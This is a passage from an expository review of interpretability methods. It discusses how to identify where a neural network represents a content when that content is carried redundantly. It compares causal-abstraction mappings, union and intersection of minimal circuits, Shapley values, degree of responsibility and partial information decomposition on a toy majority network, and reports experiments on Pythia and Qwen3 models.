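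A larger list is therefore more complete, but its parts are not simpler. This matters for minimality because a single latent in one list can be a combination of several in another. If one autoencoder has a latent for "Paris", that latent alone may be a minimal sufficient system for "the city is Paris". In a smaller autoencoder, the minimal system may contain two latents, each of which also helps represent other cities or countries. Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers look for other ways to identify basic units, or choose the autoencoder size that suits their task.

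### When any mapping is allowed

Rotations are a limited way to redraw the parts of a layer. Sutter and colleagues (2025) asked what happens with no limit except that the mapping can be reversed. They proved that any algorithm can then be aligned with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer's state determines the input exactly, so no information is lost.
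3. Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. Because the state identifies the input, a sufficiently complex mapping can use it to calculate any variable in the algorithm. Because every output is reachable, the mapping can send each patched state to one that produces the algorithm's answer. The mapping then works like a lookup table, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

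Their experiments went further than the theorem. They used Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, with an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear mappings perfectly aligned the algorithm with models of every size with random weights. They could also align it with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer mapping aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, so the mapping had evidently supplied the ability that the network lacked.

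An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. In the same model, a linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as we would expect if the mapping found something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Parasite Features*. They tried to make the gender of a subject control the number of the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but a general linear mapping can read mostly along one direction and write along another. They used a rotation followed by a linear mapping of just two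 coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, patching one of these coordinates changed the verb as the false rule predicts, much more strongly than patching with a rotation alone.

They also proved that such a mapping exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. To recognise these cases, they moved states around in the two learned dimensions and recorded the model's output. For the false rule, the direction that separated "man" from "woman" was at right angles to the one that changed the verb. For the real rule, that the verb agrees with its subject in number, the two directions could coincide. The false rule is implausible as an explanation, but its pattern also appeared for a variable that a benchmark had suggested for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from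 99.1 to 98.8 percent, although later layers may have compensated.

Requiring the mapping to work on new cases is a more promising restriction. In the 2025 study, Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, and it failed. The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but not that one learned from limited data will work on other inputs. Success on new inputs from the same narrow distribution is still weak evidence, since Makelov and colleagues also tested their MLP direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

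Philosophers met this problem earlier, when they asked what makes a physical system run a program. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system's states and the program's states, and critics argued that this condition was too easy to meet. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Chalmers replied in 1996 that the system must also divide into suitable parts whose causal relations match those in the program. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in causal abstraction, between exact agreement under interventions and showing where a network represents each variable. Showing where also requires an alignment that assigns each variable its own separate block of the network.

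## Ways of restating the condition to allow for redundancy

A network that carries a content redundantly can have many minimal sufficient systems, but someone who asks where the content is usually wants one answer. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these systems to one, or to report the redundancy itself. We can compare the proposals on the six-unit network. All six units copy the input bit, the output is the majority value of units 1 to 5, and no later unit reads the sixth, Z.

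The columns below show the three tests used earlier, which respectively require a set to reveal the bit in normal runs, keep the output at 1 in a single run whatever the other units do, and determine the output in all 64 settings. A dash means the measure does not apply.

| Proposal | Normal runs | One run, other units free | All 64 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole family of minimal sets | six sets of one | ten sets of three | one set of five |
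| Union of the minimal sets | all six units | units 1 to 5 | units 1 to 5 |
| INUS conditions | all six units | units 1 to 5 | units 1 to 5 |
| Intersection of the minimal sets | no units | no units | units 1 to 5 |
| Units in more than half of the minimal sets | no units | units 1 to 5 | units 1 to 5 |
| Smallest set | six-way tie | ten-way tie | units 1 to 5 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 each, including Z | 1/5 for units 1 to 5, 0 for Z | 1/5 for units 1 to 5, 0 for Z |
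| Responsibility | – | 1/3 for units 1 to 5, 0 for Z | – |
| Partial information decomposition | 1 bit, fully redundant across all six | – | 1 bit in units 1 to 5, divided differently by different measures |

### Requiring sufficiency in every setting

The last column is also a proposal for handling redundancy. If a set must determine the output in every setting, there is only one minimal set, so the minimality condition can stay as it is. Checking the units one at a time is enough to find that set, but verification programs cannot yet do this for a large language model.

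This set can mislead when there are backups. Suppose a main unit has activation m = x, a dormant backup has activation max(0, x − m), and the output is their sum. If experimenters can set both units freely, changing either one changes the output, so the unique set contains both. The set lists the parts that could affect the output, including a backup that carries the signal only when the main unit fails.

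### Union and INUS conditions

The union contains every unit that belongs to at least one minimal set. Chalmers proposed it for systems whose states are wholly correlated, but we can apply it to any family of minimal sets.

The single-run test closely resembles an older idea about causes. J. L. Mackie argued in 1965 that what we call a cause is often an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit burns a house down only in combination with other conditions, such as flammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler. Those conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit, but the house could also have burned down in some other way. In the single-run test, unit 1 is an INUS condition of the output being 1. It is not enough alone, but it is a necessary part of the sufficient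 set {1, 2, 3}, which is unnecessary because {3, 4, 5} would also produce that output.

Mackie called a condition that is sufficient alone or necessary in every case "at least" an INUS condition. In this wider sense, the INUS conditions are exactly the members of the union, so the two rows of the table agree.

They also share the weakness of admitting systems that match the output without causing it. In an example Mackie discussed, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London then stop work. The hooters regularly precede the end of work in London and, in suitable circumstances, are sufficient for it, but they do not cause it, because both events depend on the time of day. Similarly, Z matches the output in every normal run only because both depend on the input bit. The union excludes Z only if the test includes interventions.

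Even when the union contains the right units, it does not show how they work together. The union is the same five units whether the network needs any one of them, any three, or all five, so we cannot use it to work out how many units the network can lose. Finding the union can also take a lot of computation. We can show that a unit belongs to it by finding one sufficient set that fails without the unit, but showing that a unit does not belong may require checking every other sufficient set.

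### Intersection

The intersection of all the minimal sets contains the units that no others can replace. It is easy to find if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a set that passes never makes it fail. If the network fails without a unit, every set that lacks the unit also fails, so every sufficient set contains it. If the network works without the unit, the remaining units include a minimal set that leaves it out. The intersection is therefore the set of units whose individual removal breaks the behaviour, and finding it in a network of 476 parts takes 476 tests.

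Like any test based on single ablations, the intersection misses overdetermined causes. In the majority network, none of the five read units is indispensable in the single-run test, so the intersection is empty even though the output depends entirely on those units. If a main component has a backup that can fully replace it, the intersection contains neither.

Tsui and colleagues provide figures for a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks. They searched for circuits that kept the model's predictions on exam questions close to normal when every other part took its activation from a different question. For three of the exam subjects, they display every circuit the search found:

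| Circuits found | Median size | Parts in at least one circuit | Parts in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

The union covers between 29 and 48 percent of the model, while the intersection contains at most 15 parts. Neither looks much like any of the circuits. More searching could only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, so the difference between them is at least this large.

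### A core shared by most circuits

A compromise is to run the search several times and keep the parts that appear in most of the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this for finding stable structure in the Pythia models, where the edges selected for at least three of the five kinds of input worked much better than only the edges selected for all five.

The looser cores are also more consistent. In the largest model, the average overlap between circuits for different kinds of input rose from 37 to 66 percent once the researchers removed edges that appeared for fewer than three kinds. Repeated searches take a lot of computing, however. Extraction for the project took about 736 GPU hours, which limited the number of runs per condition.

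The majority network shows what can go wrong. In the single-run test, each read unit belongs to six of the ten minimal sets, so it would appear in about 60 percent of the results after a very large number of searches in random order. A cut-off of one half would keep all five units, and a cut-off of two thirds would keep none.

With few searches, chance also affects the result. Suppose five searches return {1, 2, 3} twice, {1, 2, 4} twice and {1, 2, 5} once. Only units 1 and 2 appear in at least three results, but together they are not sufficient. If all five searches remove units in the same order, they all return the same three units, and the core looks unique because of that order. A shared core therefore needs its own sufficiency test, and the searches need to vary in ways that could produce different circuits.

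### Returning the whole family

Reporting all the minimal sets loses no information, since we can calculate the union, the intersection and the blocking sets from them. Tsui and colleagues stress that this is not the same as rewarding variety. The right answer contains only as many minimal sets as the problem has.

Their method, Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning, trains a small neural network to propose sets. A test accepts or rejects each proposal, and training makes well-rewarded proposals more likely. The reward is hard to choose because a test that accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} does not show whether {1, 2, 3} would also have passed. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward based on one proposal at a time can lead to exactly the right family of sets for every monotonic test. Penalising large sets tends to make training settle on the smallest set and miss the others.

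They therefore reward proposals in groups. For a monotonic test, accepting a set shows that every larger set containing it is also sufficient, so each accepted proposal covers a region of possible sets. A proposal's reward is the size of the part of the group's combined region that would be lost without it. The size of a region is the probability that it contains a random set that includes each unit independently with probability 0.7. A set of three units therefore covers a region of size 0.7³ = 0.343.

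Suppose that the test accepts three proposals for the majority network:

- {1, 2, 3, 4} earns nothing, because {1, 2, 3} already covers its whole region.
- {1, 2, 3} earns 0.343 − 0.240 = 0.103, because {1, 2, 3, 4} would still cover part of its region if it were gone.
- {3, 4, 5} earns 0.343 − 0.168 = 0.175, because the only overlap with the others consists of sets that contain all five read units.

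A duplicate also earns nothing. The rewards therefore favour proposals that are both minimal and new.

Tsui and colleagues first tested this on logical formulas with 14 variables, small enough for them to list every minimal set. Each formula had about 18 minimal sets, of which the method found 12 on average, and 76 percent of its successful proposals were minimal. The best alternatives with a size penalty found about four. A method rewarded only for success found none, because it learned to propose sets of about 12 variables, many of them unnecessary.

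In Qwen3-1.7B, the search found an average of about nine different circuits per subject across ten subjects. These results are weaker because the search used only 12 questions per subject and its circuits did much worse on 24 new ones. Circuits were scored on a scale where 1 means matching the whole model and 0 means doing no better than a model with every part replaced. A circuit had to reach 0.8 to pass during the search, but the average on the new questions was 0.38. A greedy search that returned a single circuit per subject did about as well, at 0.42, so the problem is not specific to this method. But many of the circuits may belong to the family only because the search covered such a narrow range of cases.

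The other weakness is that the test was not monotonic. When the researchers added randomly chosen parts to circuits that had passed, the enlarged circuits failed 83 percent of the time. Further searching found a working circuit inside 70 percent of the failures, and about half of those circuits differed from the original. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, 56 percent of the enlarged circuits failed. A list of circuits from such a test shows that alternatives exist, but not that the list is complete or that every circuit on it contains no smaller working circuit.

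### Graded credit

We can give each unit a share of the credit instead of dividing units into those that count and those that do not. One way to do this is with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. We add the units one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, a unit gets the credit if adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Its Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it gets the credit.

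In the single-run test on the majority network, the credit goes to whichever read unit arrives third. Each of the five is equally likely to be third, and Z never makes a difference, so each read unit gets 1/5 and Z gets 0. In normal runs, the credit goes to the first unit to arrive. All six units, including Z, are equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/6.

Six units have 720 possible orders, but 12 have about 479 million. Researchers therefore use a random sample of orders, as *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does when it applies the Shapley value to units in neural networks. The paper also lists the conditions that single out this way of dividing credit, including that a unit that adds nothing to any set gets zero and that the shares add up to the value of the whole group.

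However, the Shapley value cannot measure redundancy, because the shares have to add up. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models, either of which is enough. Each gets a credit of one half, although the group would lose nothing without it. Two models that were both essential would get the same credit. Likewise, in the table for the majority network, units 1 to 5 each have a value of 1/5 whether the test needs any three of them or all five.

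Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004, called degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other units we would have to change before the outcome depended on a given unit, that unit's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When all five read units are 1, we have to change two others before unit 1 can tip the majority, so its responsibility is 1/3. If the units were split three to two, k would be 0 for each unit in the majority, and each would have a responsibility of 1. No change to the other units makes the output depend on Z, so its responsibility is 0.

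The next table compares the measures for two parts, A and B, in three arrangements. In the third, B is a dormant backup that takes over if A fails.

| Measure | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary | B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| Intersection | neither | A and B | neither |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | 1 for A, 0 for B |

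Of the four, only responsibility distinguishes all three arrangements. It handles the backup correctly because holding B at its existing value, 0, does not count as a change, and with B held there the output depends on A. Responsibility is specific to a particular run, so B would have a responsibility of 1 in a run where an experimenter had disabled A.

Units in quite different networks can still have the same responsibility. Each unit has a responsibility of 1/3 in our majority network, but also in a network where any one of three copies is enough. Responsibility also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If any one of a hundred heads were enough to produce an answer, each would have a responsibility of 1/100, and a researcher who ignored everything below 5 percent would miss all of them. Calculating responsibility exactly can also be slow, since the smallest change may involve almost any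 group of other units.

### Measuring redundancy instead of removing it

Partial information decomposition keeps the copies and measures how much information they share. It divides the information that several sources carry about a target into what is available from one source only, from each of several sources, and only from several sources together. The last kind is called synergy. In an exclusive-or of two random bits, for example, neither bit alone carries any information about the result, but the two together determine it.

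With more sources, these arrangements combine. A piece of information might be available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together, which the decomposition labels {1, 2}, {3}. No group in a label contains another, so each label is a family of minimal sufficient sets for one piece of information. In normal runs of the majority network, a single piece of information makes up the whole bit, and its label lists each of the six units by itself.

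Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, applied the method to artificial neurons. The number of possible pieces grows from 7,579 for five sources to more than 7.8 million for six, so even our toy network is about as large as anyone could decompose in full. For larger layers, they use random samples of neurons or treat groups of neurons as single sources.

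A second difficulty is that ordinary measures of information don't fix the sizes of the pieces. Six sources have only 63 such measures, one for each non-empty group. If all 64 settings of the majority network are equally likely and the target is the output, each read unit carries about 0.10 bits about the output, and the five together carry 1 bit. The separate amounts add up to only about 0.52 bits, so there must be some synergy, but the figures don't determine how much redundancy there is as well. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy, and have proposed several, based on decision theory, game theory and gambling. Ehrlich and colleagues use one based on which possibilities the sources jointly rule out.

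They calculate a single number from the pieces, called representational complexity. It is the average size of the smallest group of neurons that reveals a piece of information, weighted by the size of the piece. In networks they trained to recognise handwritten digits, this number fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next, so later layers made the information available from smaller groups of neurons.

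Representational complexity can be misleading if we read it as the size of a minimal sufficient system. Ehrlich and colleagues describe a code in which four neurons represent four equally likely values and exactly one neuron is active for each. Its representational complexity is 1, the lowest possible. But one silent neuron leaves three possible values, and two silent neurons leave two, so an observer who must always identify the value needs three neurons. The decomposition also doesn't distinguish information that later layers use from information that they don't. In normal runs, Z carries the redundant bit just as unit 1 does.

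### Choosing the simplest set

Another response is to treat all the minimal sets as candidates and choose the simplest, usually the one with the fewest parts. This does not help in the majority network, because the six sets in normal runs each contain one unit and the ten sets in the single-run test each contain three.

Preferring sparser explanations also helps little in the small trained networks of Méloux and colleagues, where sparsity did not single out one explanation. They question whether it makes sense to reject an explanation for involving a single extra unit when its rival describes a quite different computation. In GPT-2 Small, the three-edge circuit for the indirect-object task is far smaller than the 26-head circuit but a worse guide to how the intact model does the task.

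Description length is a more general version of the same idea. It measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to write it down, so it can also count the complexity of the rule that the parts follow. The result depends on the code. Suppose there are six units and any three of a particular five are sufficient. Naming three of the six units takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so all ten minimal sets have the same description length. In a code that can express "any k of these five units", specifying which unit to leave out and the value of k takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. For about half a bit more, we can describe the whole family instead of one member. A preference for short descriptions therefore need not favour a single small circuit, but we still have to justify the choice of code.

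Finding smaller circuits also takes more computation. Hadad and colleagues estimate that repeating a greedy pass over a network of 1,000 parts until no more can be removed may take on the order of a million tests. In their experiments, binary search was quick but stopped at larger circuits, while the search through blocking sets was the slowest but came closest to the smallest possible size.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

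All these proposals assume that several equally good answers are a problem. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which they are not, as long as an explanation helps us predict or control the network, or make better decisions about it. They suggest that we expect a single explanation partly because people prefer a coherent story and a definite conclusion. Philosophers who accept several explanations of one thing often have in mind explanations that serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed, and still found many incompatible answers.

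They interpret the dispute about "illusory" subspaces this way. Makelov and colleagues had objected that patching along a direction can work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that such a direction still supports prediction and control. The direction succeeds if those are the goals, but it may fail if the goal is to describe the mechanism.

For researchers who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria. An explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and leave out a part only for a causal reason. These criteria would rule out {1, 2, 3} as an account of the majority network, because nothing in the network's causal structure justifies omitting units 4 and 5.

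On the pragmatic view, {1, 2, 3} is a good answer, because these units predict the output in every normal run and anyone who can set all three controls it completely. Using the same set to say where the bit is causes a problem, because that normally implies that the bit is not also somewhere else. Suppose the bit is 1 and an experimenter sets units 1, 2 and 3 to 0. The output changes to 0, but units 4, 5 and Z still carry the 1, and a probe could recover it. The experimenter has full control of the output but has not erased the bit from the network.

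A pragmatist could reply that a good explanation should also predict the results of ablations and probes. But to predict all of them, it would have to mention every copy, including the one that no later unit reads. Three units are enough to set the output, but not to show everywhere the bit is.
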